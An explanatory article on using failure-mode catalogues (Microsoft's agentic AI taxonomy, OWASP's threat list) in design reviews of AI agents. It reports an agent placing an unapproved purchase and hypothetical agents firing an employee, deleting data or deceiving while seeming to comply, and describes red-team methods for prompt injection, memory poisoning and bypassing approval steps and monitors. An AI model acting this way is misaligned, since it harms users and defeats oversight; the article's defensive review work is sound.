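# Failure-mode catalogues for agentic AI systems and how to use them in a design review

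## Agents, failure modes and design reviews

An agentic system is software in which a language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots, chooses steps and carries them out through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a database. A failure-mode catalogue is a published, structured list of the ways such a system can go wrong. Teams use catalogues mainly in design reviews, where they examine a system's planned structure, permissions and data flows without having to run it. For each entry in the catalogue, reviewers ask whether the failure could happen in their system and write down what would prevent or reveal it. The practice comes from reliability engineering for weapons and spacecraft, and software security has a similar one called threat modelling.

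### The parts of an agent

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, describes an AI agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools and some discretion over which actions to take. This discretion separates an agent from an ordinary script, whose author fixes every step in advance.

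In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser on a user's behalf, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. To search, Operator needed Fowler's logins for grocery delivery services, which also gave it access to the credit cards saved there. It found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then moved on to Instacart and bought a carton without Fowler's agreement. The eggs were delivered to his door, and the charge was $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Instacart* page.

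The model reads the request and each web page and picks the next click. Its instructions come from the developer's standing text, the user's request and, in Operator's case, any custom instructions the user has saved for particular sites (OpenAI, *Introducing Operator*). The agent acts through tools, here a remote browser. Memory is what the agent keeps. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from a software security non-profit, separates short-term memory, which covers one session and would hold the $20 minimum, for instance, from long-term memory, which persists between sessions.

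An agent's permissions are whatever its accounts and credentials allow. Fowler had asked for a search, but the agent was able to place the egg order because the same login covered both searching and buying.

Some systems add other agents. OWASP describes a coordinating agent that hands subtasks to specialists. A shopping service built that way might have one agent compare prices and another check out, and failures could also occur in the messages between them. Finally, an approval step requires a person to agree before the agent acts. In its announcement of Operator, as quoted by Futurism, OpenAI promised that the agent would request approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order.

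Developers draw the lines between these parts differently. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* divides an agent into four layers: the model, the harness (roughly, the instructions and guardrails around the model), the tools and the environment. It warns that a careless choice in the harness, tools or environment can undermine a well-trained model. A design review that covers only the model will therefore miss much of what can go wrong.

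### Cause, failure mode and effect

Reliability engineers distinguish between a failure's mode, cause and effect. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), for decades a reference text in the field, defines a failure mode as the way a failure is observed. The cause is the defect or process that produces the failure. The effect is its consequence, which the analyst traces for the part itself, the next level up, and the whole system.

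In the egg case, the failure mode is that Operator submits an order without asking. The local effect is that a shop receives an unapproved order. At the next level up, the shop charges the saved card. The end effect is that the user has paid for something they didn't want.

The cause is unknown. OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and that the company was still examining why confirmations sometimes failed to appear. Perhaps the model treated a request to find as a request to buy. Perhaps the saved card mattered, because OpenAI had trained Operator to hand control to the user for payment details, and with a card on file there may have been none to enter. Or the fault may have been in the software between the model and the user.

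A design review can make progress without knowing which of the three explanations is right. A checkout that refuses every order lacking the user's own click would stop this failure mode under all of them. A feature like this, which prevents, limits or reveals a failure, is called a control. Thinking in failure modes therefore has a large practical advantage for agents, because the reasons for a language model's choices are often hard to establish, even afterwards.

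A threat is a failure mode that someone causes on purpose. Suppose a shop hid text in a product page telling visiting agents to buy at once, and Operator followed it. Security engineers call this indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. The failure mode and the effects would be the same as in Fowler's case, but the cause would be an attacker.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

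The engineering method behind the catalogues is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military first described in 1949 in MIL-P-1629. *Usability Challenges of Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) within the V-Model* (Perreault, Gallegos and colleagues, 2026) calls FMEA a substantial shift because it had engineers predict failures beforehand, when they had previously relied on testing to deal with them after the design was complete. According to *Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* (Dziak, 2024), NASA engineers reworked the method in the 1960s for the Apollo missions, and car makers took it up in the 1970s. Some histories credit Ford with inventing the method in 1977, but *75 Years of FMEAs* (Barsalou, 2024) points out that both Ford and Toyota were using it before then.

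An FMEA is a large table with a row for each failure mode. The columns below follow Perreault and colleagues' sample worksheet, with the egg order as a hypothetical row.

| Column | What the team writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Element | A part of the system | Approval step before checkout |
| Function | What the part should do | Get the user's agreement before any order |
| Failure mode | How it fails to do that | The order goes through with no request |
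| Local effect | What happens at that part | The shop receives an unapproved order |
| Final effect | What happens to the system or user | The user pays for unwanted goods |
| Cause | What produces the failure mode | Perhaps the model takes a search for a purchase |
| Existing controls | Proven protections already in the design | None that works without the model's cooperation |
| Severity, occurrence, detection | Three scores from 1 to 10 | 4, 5, 9 |
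| Priority number | The product of the scores | 180 |
| Mitigation | A change to the design | Checkout refuses orders without the user's click and reports each attempt |
| New scores and product | The same scores after the change | 4, 1, 2, giving 8 |
| Evidence | Proof that the change works | A test in which the model tries to check out alone |

Teams score severity for the final effect, occurrence for the likelihood of the failure mode, and detection for the chance of noticing it in time to prevent that effect. The detection scale is reversed, so 10 means the failure is hardest to notice. The product of the three scores ranges from 1 to 1,000. Teams start with the highest products, which rank the rows but do not measure how much worse one is than another. Severity stays at 4 after the redesign because the score assumes that the failure has happened. Design changes usually affect the other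 two scores.

The 1–10 scores are one of several conventions. In 1980, the Department of Defense used four severity classes, from catastrophic to minor. Where possible, it also wanted likelihoods based on test data for the actual equipment. A team designing a new agent rarely has comparable data, so its occurrence score is mostly judgement.

The 1980 standard also contains something close to a small catalogue. Analysts had to check every part for at least these conditions: operating too early, failing to operate on time, operating intermittently, failing to stop on time, losing output, giving degraded output, and any other condition specific to the system. The list works well for an approval step, which can fail to appear (Fowler's case) or appear only some of the time, as OpenAI described. Only the catch-all at the end would lead a reviewer to hidden text in a product page. The standard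 also excluded software.

Microsoft closed that gap for agents by carrying out an FMEA on current and expected agent designs. The work was done by its AI Red Team, a group that attacks AI systems to test them, and led to the *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* in April 2025. Microsoft had already listed the failure modes of older kinds of AI system in 2019 (*New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents*, 2025). An FMEA derives failure modes from the parts of one system, but a catalogue lists them without that system, so each team that uses the catalogue has to work out how they apply to its own.

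Teams can do a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) badly. Perreault and colleagues recount a 1991 study by McKinney, who examined FMEAs from nine vendors for seven deficiencies, including missing causes, careless severity ratings, narrow scope and late delivery. Every vendor's work had some of them, and at least one vendor's had all seven, although the contracts included the 1980 standard, which addressed each one. The Department of Defense had acknowledged that the greatest criticism of the method was probably its limited use in improving designs, which it blamed on analyses done late or in isolation from the designers.

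### The four questions of threat modelling

Security engineers developed their own form of design review, called threat modelling, which means analysing a representation of a system, usually a diagram, for security and privacy problems. Much of modern practice is based on four questions. A team first asks "What are we working on?", which people often answer with a whiteboard sketch, and then "What can go wrong?". For each problem it finds, the team asks "What are we going to do about it?". Finally, it reviews the analysis by asking "Did we do a good job?"

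*Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains the wording of the four questions, which took shape between 2006 and 2014. "Working on" directs attention to the part of the system the team can still change. "Do about it" is broader than "fix" because a team may also accept a risk, hand it to someone else or drop the feature. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, changes "a good job" in the last question to "a good enough job". Shostack sees the appeal for beginners but thinks the change draws attention away from long-term improvement.

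A catalogue helps a team answer the question "What can go wrong?". Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes a procedure in which the team works out, for every category, whether the failure could happen in its own system, what circumstances would allow it, and which control, if any, would stop or reveal it. The team must first settle what it is working on. For example, it cannot judge whether memory poisoning (the planting of false facts or instructions in what an agent stores and later recalls) applies until the system diagram shows whether the agent has a long-term memory and what can write to it.

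Shostack deliberately kept "What can go wrong?" open, to widen the range of answers and to let people take part who have never read a threat list. A catalogue works somewhat against those aims, because reviewers may stop thinking when they reach the end of the list. This is presumably why the Manifesto recommends creativity alongside a systematic approach.

### Catalogues and ad hoc testing

The usual alternative to reviewing a design against a catalogue is to build the agent and try to break it. In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail. Ad hoc testing is guided by the tester's ideas and experience rather than a list of what must be covered. Some red teaming is ad hoc, but a red team can also work from a list, and Microsoft now tells red teams to treat the newest categories in its catalogue as mandatory.

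The most obvious difference is that a catalogue review can be done earlier than ad hoc testing. The review needs only a drawing, whereas testing needs something that runs, and by then some flaws take a lot of work to fix. Microsoft gives the example of authentication between agents, which takes much less work to build in from the start than to add after deployment.

With a catalogue, a team also asks the same questions about every design, regardless of who attends the review. Ad hoc design reviews, like ad hoc tests, depend on the people doing them. *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) drew on 20 commercial threat-modelling projects and found that the practice was still largely ad hoc, relying on whiteboard sessions and the participants' experience. Experts seldom consulted the available threat lists systematically and thought them most useful for beginners. They may be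 right about their own needs, but whether structure helps reviewers find more problems is a question for experiments.

Yskout and colleagues observe that revising a threat model later often means repeating the whole process, so a team saves itself work by writing down its assumptions and reasons. The Department of Defense required a written rationale for every recommended action that a team declined to take, as well as a list of the items it had left out of the analysis. A tester's log normally leaves out anything the tester didn't think to try.

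Unlike a catalogue, ad hoc testing can find failures nobody has named. Microsoft's first catalogue was largely a forecast. After twelve months of red teaming deployed agents, the company reported that the work had confirmed some of its predictions, disproved others and revealed failure modes it had not anticipated. It added seven categories to the catalogue.

Either method could have missed Operator's failure to ask for confirmation. A reviewer using a catalogue entry about approval steps would have found that OpenAI had written a rule requiring confirmation, and might have marked the entry as covered without asking what enforced the rule. A tester could have run a dozen shopping tasks and seen a confirmation every time, because the failure was only occasional.

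## Microsoft's taxonomy of failure modes, 2025 and 2026

Microsoft published its catalogue in April 2025 with 27 failure modes and added seven in a June 2026 revision. Its forerunners covered older kinds of AI. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) sorted failures into intentional and unintentional ones. In 2020, Microsoft compiled the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a list of security failures, with the research organisation MITRE and 11 others. That list has since grown into MITRE ATLAS.

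### How Microsoft made the first version

The AI Red Team started from a World Economic Forum definition of agentic systems as "autonomous systems that sense and act upon their environment to achieve goals". Because this definition is broad, the team broke it down into five abilities: acting autonomously, observing an environment, changing it, remembering, and collaborating with other agents. Most agentic systems have at least some of these abilities, and Microsoft expected failures to arise in them.

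To find out what people were building, the team interviewed outside practitioners who develop agents and agent frameworks. It also consulted groups inside Microsoft, including researchers, security staff, the Office of Responsible AI and the teams building the company's own agents. It then reviewed existing systems by trying to make them fail and by reading their code and threat models. Because Microsoft wanted the catalogue to cover future agents too, the team also talked to researchers working on upcoming designs.

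Microsoft describes this work as an FMEA, but the published catalogue lacks much of what an FMEA worksheet contains, including scores and a column for causes. Leaving out the scores is reasonable, since they depend on the particular system. A more serious gap is that the entries do not record whether red teamers produced a failure in a working agent, an interviewee worried about it, or someone inferred it from a diagram. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a survey of threats to agents, warns that a documented threat may never have been demonstrated against an agentic system, and it separately analyses the studies that carried out concrete attacks. Reviewers should treat the 2025 entries as hypotheses about the design under review, some better supported than others.

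### The grid

Microsoft sorts the 27 modes by whether they are new with agents and whether they concern safety or security.

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | Organizational knowledge loss; harms of allocation in multi-user scenarios; prioritization leading to user safety issues; intra-agent responsible AI (RAI) issues | Agent compromise; agent injection; agent impersonation; agent provisioning poisoning; agent flow manipulation; multi-agent jailbreaks |
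| Existing | Hallucinations; misinterpretation of instructions; bias amplification; parasocial relationships; insufficient transparency and accountability; insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent; user impersonation | Cross-domain prompt injection (XPIA); memory poisoning and theft; targeted knowledge base poisoning; function compromise and malicious functions; human-in-the-loop bypass; excessive agency; incorrect permissions; insufficient isolation; loss of data provenance; resource exhaustion |

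In a security failure, the system loses confidentiality, integrity or availability. A safety failure typically harms users or society, for example by giving one group of people worse service than another. Novel modes are those nobody has observed in generative AI without agents. Existing modes also occur in other AI systems but are more likely or more damaging in an agent.

An existing failure mode can be more serious than a novel one. In 2025 Microsoft thought XPIA, its name for indirect prompt injection, was potentially the most significant failure mode of all, and it classed XPIA as existing. The line between novel and existing is also blurry in places. Microsoft lists organizational knowledge loss as novel but calls it a subset of overreliance, which can also happen with an ordinary chatbot.

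Microsoft's division between safety and security does not separate accidents from attacks. Excessive agency, for example, is a security mode, but Microsoft's scenario for it has no attacker. A manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent, which has access to every function of the personnel system, dismisses the employee. A team that splits the grid between security staff and everyone else can therefore expect some rows to need both.

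The taxonomy lists failures of the approval step under both security and safety. Human-in-the-loop bypass is a security mode in which an attacker gets round the approval step or persuades the user to approve something malicious. Insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent is a safety mode in which the agent asks for approval but leaves out what the user needs to know, such as who will receive an email.

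Operator's unapproved egg order doesn't fit the bypass entry, which requires an attacker, or the consent entry, which requires a request for approval that Fowler never got. The closest entry is probably excessive agency, or misinterpretation of instructions if the model took "find" to mean "buy". But both concern the agent's choice of action, so a reviewer could work through them without asking whether the approval step might fail to appear. The Department of Defense's 1980 list is better at prompting that question because it has an entry for failing to operate on time.

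### The less obvious modes

The novel security modes differ mainly in where the attacker gets in. In agent compromise, the attacker gives an existing agent new instructions or replaces its model. In agent injection, the attacker adds one or more hostile agents, which could sway decisions in a system that works by consensus. In agent impersonation, the added agent poses as one that the others already trust. In agent provisioning poisoning, the attacker tampers with the process that creates new agents, so that they are corrupted from the start. In agent flow manipulation, the attacker changes the order of the agents' work or ends it early, perhaps to skip a checking agent.

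A jailbreak is text that gets a model to ignore its rules, and developers usually defend against it by filtering for known patterns. In a multi-agent jailbreak, the text can form only as the agents pass work along, so a filter on the user's input has nothing to match.

Two of the safety modes have misleading names. "Intra-agent RAI issues" concern messages between agents, which may contain harmful material that users see when they open the raw output to find out how the system reached a decision. In "user impersonation", the agent passes for a human, and a new colleague might tell it something important, believing that a person is listening. Another mode, "prioritization leading to user safety issues", covers agents that put their task ahead of people or other systems. For example, an agent might delete a database's existing entries to make room for new ones.

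Targeted knowledge base poisoning is easily confused with memory poisoning, but it corrupts reference material the agent consults, such as a file of feedback on employees, rather than the agent's own memory. With incorrect permissions, an agent can access data its user can't, so the user may be able to get that data through the agent. With insufficient isolation, an agent's open-ended actions, such as running code it has written, can affect systems outside its job. Loss of data provenance occurs when agents pass data on without the labels showing where it came from and who may see it, so a filter at the end can't identify what to withhold.

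Some of Microsoft's category names differ between the grid and the detailed entries. "Function compromise" in the grid becomes "tool compromise" in the entries, and "memory poisoning and theft" becomes "memory poisoning". The memory poisoning entry doesn't cover theft, so a team working only from the entries could miss the risk of someone stealing what the agent remembers.

### The fields of an entry

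Each of the ten novel entries has five fields. The entry for harms of allocation in multi-user scenarios is a good example because it involves no attacker. According to the description, an agent serving several people has to balance their priorities, and biases in the underlying model may lead it to favour some of them. The potential impact field includes little more than a remark that the impact depends heavily on context. The potential effects are user harm, user trust erosion and incorrect decision-making. The systems where the failure is likely are those that must balance competing priorities without explicit rules. In the sample scenario, an agent that manages calendars for staff around the world favours those in the United States and leaves the others with worse working hours.

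The field for likely systems helps a reviewer rule out entries quickly. For a shopping agent like Operator, which works alone for one person, the reviewer can set aside all six novel security entries on a first pass because they list multi-agent systems as the likely setting. Intra-agent RAI issues can also go, because there are no other agents to exchange messages with, as can harms of allocation, because there is only one user to serve, and organizational knowledge loss, because it concerns organisations. Of the ten novel entries, only prioritization leading to user safety issues remains.

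The field can also suggest a control. It lists systems without explicit priority rules as likely to exhibit harms of allocation, so writing such rules takes a design out of that group.

This filtering can wrongly drop a row, because a failure "likely to occur in" one kind of system may also occur in others. The description of agent compromise doesn't require a second agent, and an attacker could give a lone shopping agent new instructions. It is safer to drop a row only when the drawing lacks something the failure needs, and to record what is missing. If someone later adds a second agent to handle checkout, the team will know which rows to bring back.

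The 17 existing entries have no fields for likely systems, impact or effects, but each has a short explanation of why agents increase the risk. Many of these explanations amount to greater autonomy, which nearly every agent has, so they give no reason to drop an entry. The five abilities are more useful for deciding what to drop. For example, an agent that consults no stored documents has no knowledge base to poison. Indirect prompt injection will stay on the list in almost every review, since it needs only an agent that reads outside content.

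### Effects and controls

Microsoft defines eight effects for use across the catalogue:

- Agent misalignment: the agent pursues a purpose that its user or creator does not want.
- Agent action abuse: an attacker uses the agent's powers for a malicious task, while the agent keeps its original purpose as well.
- Agent denial of service: the agent can no longer do its job, or does it so badly that it is useless.
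- Incorrect decision-making: the system or its user decides wrongly because of flawed information or reasoning.
- User trust erosion: users lose trust in a system, process or organisation, which affects how they deal with it later.
- Impact outside the intended environment: the agent affects something beyond its boundaries, for better or worse.
- User harm: the user suffers physical, psychosocial or other harm.
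- Knowledge loss: a person, an organisation or society loses knowledge or abilities.

The listed effects are too general to rank the entries. All six novel security entries list the same six effects, so a reviewer can't use them to tell which entry matters most. None of the ten novel entries lists impact outside the intended environment as an effect. That effect almost exactly matches insufficient isolation, which has no effects field because it is an existing mode. A team that wants severity scores will have to write its own effects, saying who loses what in its system.

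Microsoft groups the main design controls into seven areas. One area depends on trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one.

| Area | What the designers should do |
|---|---|
| Identity | Give each agent a unique identifier, so that its permissions can be narrow and the logs show which agent did what |
| Memory hardening | Limit which parts can read or write each memory, set trust boundaries between kinds of memory, and let users change what the system has stored |
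| Control flow | Use fixed rules to decide which steps must happen and which tools and data are available at each point |
| Environment isolation | Confine the agent to the data, screen elements or physical space that its task needs |
| User experience | Show people enough to give informed consent and to audit the agent |
| Logging and monitoring | Keep an audit trail that allows timely detection of failures |
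| Controls on indirect prompt injection | Limit trust in outside data and help the model tell data from instructions |

The paper does not match these controls to individual failure modes, so reviewers have to. For the egg order, a checkout that requires the user's own click before any purchase is a control on the flow. Microsoft acknowledges that such rules remove some of the freedom that makes an agent useful, and says the right balance depends on the context. The click is easy to justify for groceries, but an agent that investigates security alerts may need more freedom.

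In 2025 Microsoft was wary of relying on consent screens. It cited research on website cookie banners as evidence that software makers struggle to obtain meaningful consent, and noted that attackers had learned to wear people down with repeated login prompts. Red teaming the following year added to its concern.

### The 2026 revision

Microsoft says that open-source agent frameworks spread faster than security specialists were prepared for. OpenClaw, launched in January 2026, received more than 336,000 stars on GitHub, and users created over 2,100 agents with it within 48 hours of its release. An audit soon afterwards found 512 vulnerabilities. Within the first week, over 1,800 exposed installations were leaking access keys and other credentials. The add-on marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins, including some that stole credentials and were disguised as trading bots.

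The Model Context Protocol (MCP) became the usual standard for connecting models to outside tools. In 2025, vulnerability databases gained 99 entries for MCP-related software.

Microsoft's third reason for the revision was that computer-use agents, which operate graphical interfaces much as a person would, had moved from research into production. The first version had no category for them. That seems to have been an oversight as much as a result of later changes in the technology, since a computer-use agent had already had eggs delivered to Fowler about two months before Microsoft published the first version.

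The last reason was the evidence from twelve months of red teaming.

| Added mode | Definition |
|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A third-party component, such as a plugin or prompt template, brings in natural-language instructions that change the agent's behaviour without any change to program code |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the legitimate task quietly redirect the agent's final goal, without fully compromising the agent |
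| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or greater permissions, and the coordinating agent does not check |
| Computer-use agent visual attack | Something on screen looks harmless to people but contains instructions for the agent |
| Session context contamination | Data that an attacker introduces early in a session biases the agent's later reasoning, and no single step triggers a safety control |
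| MCP or plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the trust built into tool protocols, for instance by altering a tool's description or having one server override another |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals internal details, such as its tools, its memory or the rules for when it asks for approval |

Some of the new entries refine older ones. Microsoft separated goal hijacking from agent compromise because the first version did not distinguish clearly enough between how an attacker gets in and what the attacker wants the agent to do. It added an entry on MCP and plugins because the entry on function compromise predated the standard protocols. Disclosure was mostly a reputational problem for a simple chatbot, but in an agent the same details can show an attacker what to target.

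The additions also overlap. A poisoned tool description could count as supply chain compromise, MCP abuse or the older tool compromise. Several of the new names describe causes, in the reliability engineering sense, so one control on the action, such as a checkout that requires the user to click, may address several rows, including the visual attack and goal hijacking.

The revision also expands the controls. Microsoft wants teams to keep an inventory of every outside component, including tool descriptions, and pin each to a specific version. In high-risk systems, agents should prove their identity cryptographically, and a coordinating agent should not grant extra permissions based only on another agent's claims. The design should resist contamination within a session by tracking where each piece of context came from, keeping retrieved content apart from trusted instructions and limiting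 how much outside material can influence the session.

The advice on approval steps is the most detailed. Fixed rules should decide when the agent asks for approval. The request should break a compound action into its parts and describe them from the actual tool calls, because an agent's own description might make a harmful action sound harmless. Actions that are hard to reverse or could do wide damage need stronger approval. The system should also monitor for unusual numbers of requests, which may mean someone is trying to tire the user out.

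### What a year of red teaming found

Microsoft's red teamers exploited bypasses of the approval step more consistently than any other failure mode, "at very high frequency". Sometimes they wore users down with requests. They also manipulated systems in which the approval step did not reliably appear, and they split harmful actions into steps that looked too minor to need review. In several engagements, an attack chain that began with outside content led to serious results, such as stolen data, with no human involvement after someone started the agent.

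Indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning occurred at "high frequency", often together. Injection was the most reliable way to compromise an agent, which confirms much of what Microsoft predicted in 2025. When the injected instructions are stored in the agent's long-term memory, the attacker needs to succeed only once, because the agent carries them into later sessions.

Microsoft calls session context contamination and gradual escalation highly effective and hard to detect. No single step looks abnormal, so a monitor has to examine the whole session, and most of the systems the red team tested had no monitor that could. Many of the most damaging attack chains depended on first learning how the system worked, which the red teamers could often do just by asking it.

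These findings are a good guide to where a review should begin, but reviewers cannot use them to fill in the occurrence column of an FMEA worksheet. Microsoft's announcement describes the frequencies in words rather than counts, and omits the number of engagements and failed attempts. Red teamers also favour methods that work, so even exact counts would describe determined attackers and reveal little about how often an agent fails in everyday use.

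Microsoft also doesn't say which of its 2025 predictions the year's work disproved, so teams using the first version can't tell which rows they could most safely move to the bottom of their list. None of the ten modes that Microsoft labelled novel in 2025 appears among the reported findings. Those attacks may seldom have worked, few of the systems may have had several agents, or Microsoft may have chosen to report other things. This evidence isn't enough to justify dropping the rows for those modes, but a reviewer short of time could reasonably start with approval steps and prompt injection.

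The evidence is also lopsided, because all seven additions are things an attacker can exploit and all the reported findings concern attacks. This is to be expected from a red team, whose job is breaking into systems. The eleven safety modes, which include biased scheduling and users growing attached to an agent, gained no comparable support. Some of them develop over months of ordinary use, so a red-team engagement would probably never reveal them.

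### Limits and proper use

Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy leaves out failures that agents inherit from their models, unless the agent adds something new to the problem. It includes hallucinations, for instance, because an agent may act on false information before anyone notices. But it has no separate entry for ordinary jailbreaks, in which a user persuades a model to break its rules. The design review team therefore needs a separate assessment of the model.

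Microsoft also said that the list was not exhaustive, and its own researchers have since shown one large gap. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, posted in forums, exchanged messages and traded goods. In one test, a single malicious message reached all six agents in the group. Each disclosed private data and passed the message on. The message circulated for over twelve minutes and used more than 100 model calls, billed to the agents' owners. In another test, a false accusation against one agent drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented supporting evidence.

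A reviewer could file the spreading message under indirect prompt injection and the wasted calls under resource exhaustion. Both would be correct for each agent on its own, but neither category covers whether one agent's failure will cause another to fail. None of the seven additions covers this either, although the experiment came out before the revision and Pete Bryan, who led the first version of the taxonomy, was one of the researchers. Teams whose agents will interact with other people's agents should add the question to their reviews themselves.

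A second catalogue may fill some gaps, but agreement between catalogues is weaker evidence when the same people contributed to both. Microsoft notes that Bryan and Daniel Jones, both members of the AI Red Team, also sat on OWASP's expert review board for agentic systems.

These gaps support Microsoft's advice that the catalogue is "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". A team using it as a checklist could tick off human-in-the-loop bypass once the design has an approval step. Threat modelling also requires the team to work out when that step would fail. For example, the model might be able to skip it, or the approval request might show the agent's summary instead of the real action. The red-team results suggest that these details determine whether an approval step provides any protection.

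Microsoft doesn't completely follow its own advice. The same announcement makes four of the new categories mandatory tests for any agent that touches production data or external surfaces, and one of the four is the visual attack on computer-use agents. Read literally, this rule requires a team to run that test even on an agent that handles only text. In a design review, the team could drop that row and write down why.

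## OWASP's threat list and its six questions about a design

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is an open community that publishes free guidance on software security. In February 2025 its Agentic Security Initiative released *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, a catalogue of 15 threats to AI agents. Version 1.1, from December 2025, lists 17 threats, numbered T1 to T17. OWASP had published no newer version by early December 2026.

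OWASP's list covers only threats that are new with agents or take a different form in them, and its other guides cover the rest. For example, Microsoft's catalogue has a row for poisoned reference documents, but OWASP covers them in a separate list for language-model applications. A team using T1 to T17 will need that list as well.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), the launch post for a related OWASP list, calls version 1.1 of the threat list a minor update. Parts of version 1.1 are out of date. One passage still explains why OWASP has not introduced a supply-chain threat, although T17 is one.

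### The six questions

OWASP sorts its threats by features of the design, whereas Microsoft sorts its entries by novelty and kind of harm. OWASP uses six yes-or-no questions that a reviewer can answer from a diagram of the design, and each yes identifies a group of threats to examine.

| Question (shortened) | Threat | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent choose its own steps? | T6 Intent breaking and goal manipulation | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to do |
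| | T7 Misaligned and deceptive behaviours | The agent pursues its goal by harmful or forbidden means, perhaps while seeming to comply |
| | T8 Repudiation and untraceability | Nobody can establish afterwards what the agent did or why |
| Does it rely on stored memory? | T1 Memory poisoning | An attacker plants false or malicious data in what the agent remembers |
| | T5 Cascading hallucination attacks | The model makes something up, and later steps or other agents build on it |
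| Does it act through tools? | T2 Tool misuse | An attacker tricks the agent into harmful use of tools it may legitimately use |
| | T3 Privilege compromise | An attacker exploits badly managed permissions |
| | T4 Resource overload | An attacker exhausts computing power, memory or outside services |
| | T11 Unexpected remote code execution and code attacks | The agent writes or runs code that serves an attacker |
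| | T16 Insecure inter-agent protocol abuse | An attacker exploits weak checks in the protocols that link agents to tools and to each other |
| | T17 Supply chain compromise | A harmful component, such as a plugin, model or prompt template, becomes part of the agent |
| Does it rely on authentication? | T9 Identity spoofing and impersonation | An attacker acts under the identity of a user or an agent |
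| Does it need people? | T10 Overwhelming human in the loop | Reviewers get so many or such confusing requests that they stop checking properly |
| | T15 Human manipulation | A compromised agent uses a person's trust to get them to do something harmful |
| Does it rely on several interacting agents? | T12 Agent communication poisoning | An attacker puts false information into messages between agents |
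| | T13 Rogue agents | A malicious or compromised agent operates inside the system |
| | T14 Human attacks on multi-agent systems | A person exploits the way agents delegate to and trust each other |

Some of these threats sound alike, such as tool misuse (T2) and privilege compromise (T3). In tool misuse, the agent stays within its permissions, as in OWASP's example of a booking agent that an attacker tricks into reserving 500 seats instead of one. In privilege compromise, the agent has permissions it shouldn't have. For example, an attacker might persuade an agent to take on administrator rights for supposed troubleshooting, then use a configuration error to keep them.

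Version 1.1 extended identity spoofing (T9) to include the theft of an agent's own credentials. Someone who copies a long-lived access token from badly configured cloud storage can act as the agent without interacting with the model. Guardrails on the conversation don't prevent this, which is a good reason to ask about authentication separately.

The three multi-agent threats differ in what the attacker controls. In T12 the attacker controls the messages between agents, and in T13 the attacker controls a whole agent. In T14 the attacker may control only their own request, which the agents pass back and forth until the system treats it as if one of them had already validated it.

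### Where the questions mislead

The questions do some of the filtering that Microsoft leaves to its readers, but only roughly. An agentic system by definition chooses its steps and acts through tools, so two of the six answers are always yes. Those two answers make nine of the 17 threats applicable, so the other four questions can rule out at most eight.

Answering "no" to a question can also exclude a threat that still applies. Cascading hallucination depends on the question about memory, but in OWASP's description false information also spreads through tool use and messages between agents. Reviewers could therefore miss this threat in a group of agents with no stored memory. They could miss human manipulation in a similar way, since an agent that needs no human help to function can still give its user a false bank account number. Reviewers should read the threat's definition before accepting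 a "no", and write down which part of the definition their design rules out.

None of the six questions covers whether the agent reads anything that an outsider can write. This is the most serious gap, because such content makes indirect prompt injection possible. In OWASP's sample analysis of a workplace copilot, an assistant with access to a user's email, files and calendar, eight of the 11 threats have an example that begins with an indirect prompt injection. The results include poisoned memory, a data leak through a calendar invitation and a fraudulent bank transfer.

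Indirect prompt injection has no T number. OWASP discusses it mainly under goal manipulation and refers readers to its list for language-model applications. A team can easily cover indirect prompt injection by adding a seventh question about outside content and listing every place where such content enters the design.

### The playbooks

OWASP attaches a playbook of controls to each question. Each playbook has three steps, which OWASP labels proactive (prevention), reactive (response) and detective (monitoring). The table gives one control from each.

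| Playbook for | Proactive | Reactive | Detective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing steps | Restrict the agent's access to tools | Block unintended shifts in its goals | Keep logs that nobody can alter |
| Memory | Keep users' sessions separate | Restore memory to an earlier, validated state | Track how stored knowledge has changed |
| Tools | Run tools in a sealed environment and reset it after each use | Require the user's approval for financial, medical or administrative actions | Suspend processes that exceed resource limits |
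| Authentication | Issue credentials that soon expire | Require a person or two agents to validate high-risk authentication changes | Flag privileged actions outside the agent's normal scope |
| People | Limit the number of requests that reach reviewers | Track how often the agent tries to change its goals | Flag decisions that go from denial to approval in suspicious circumstances |
| Several agents | Authenticate and encrypt messages | Isolate a rogue agent along with its memory | Watch for unexpected changes of role |

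The questions do not map quite one to one onto the playbooks. Privilege compromise and protocol abuse fall under the question about tools, but OWASP's overview also assigns them to the authentication playbook. The step labels are unreliable too. For example, OWASP classes user approval as a reactive control, even though approval comes before the action and so prevents harm.

That approval rule would have covered Operator's egg order, as long as something other than the model enforced it. Many other controls are harder to show on a design diagram. "Probabilistic truth-checking" of new memories, for instance, is so vague that the team would have to specify which component checks which memories, and against which source.

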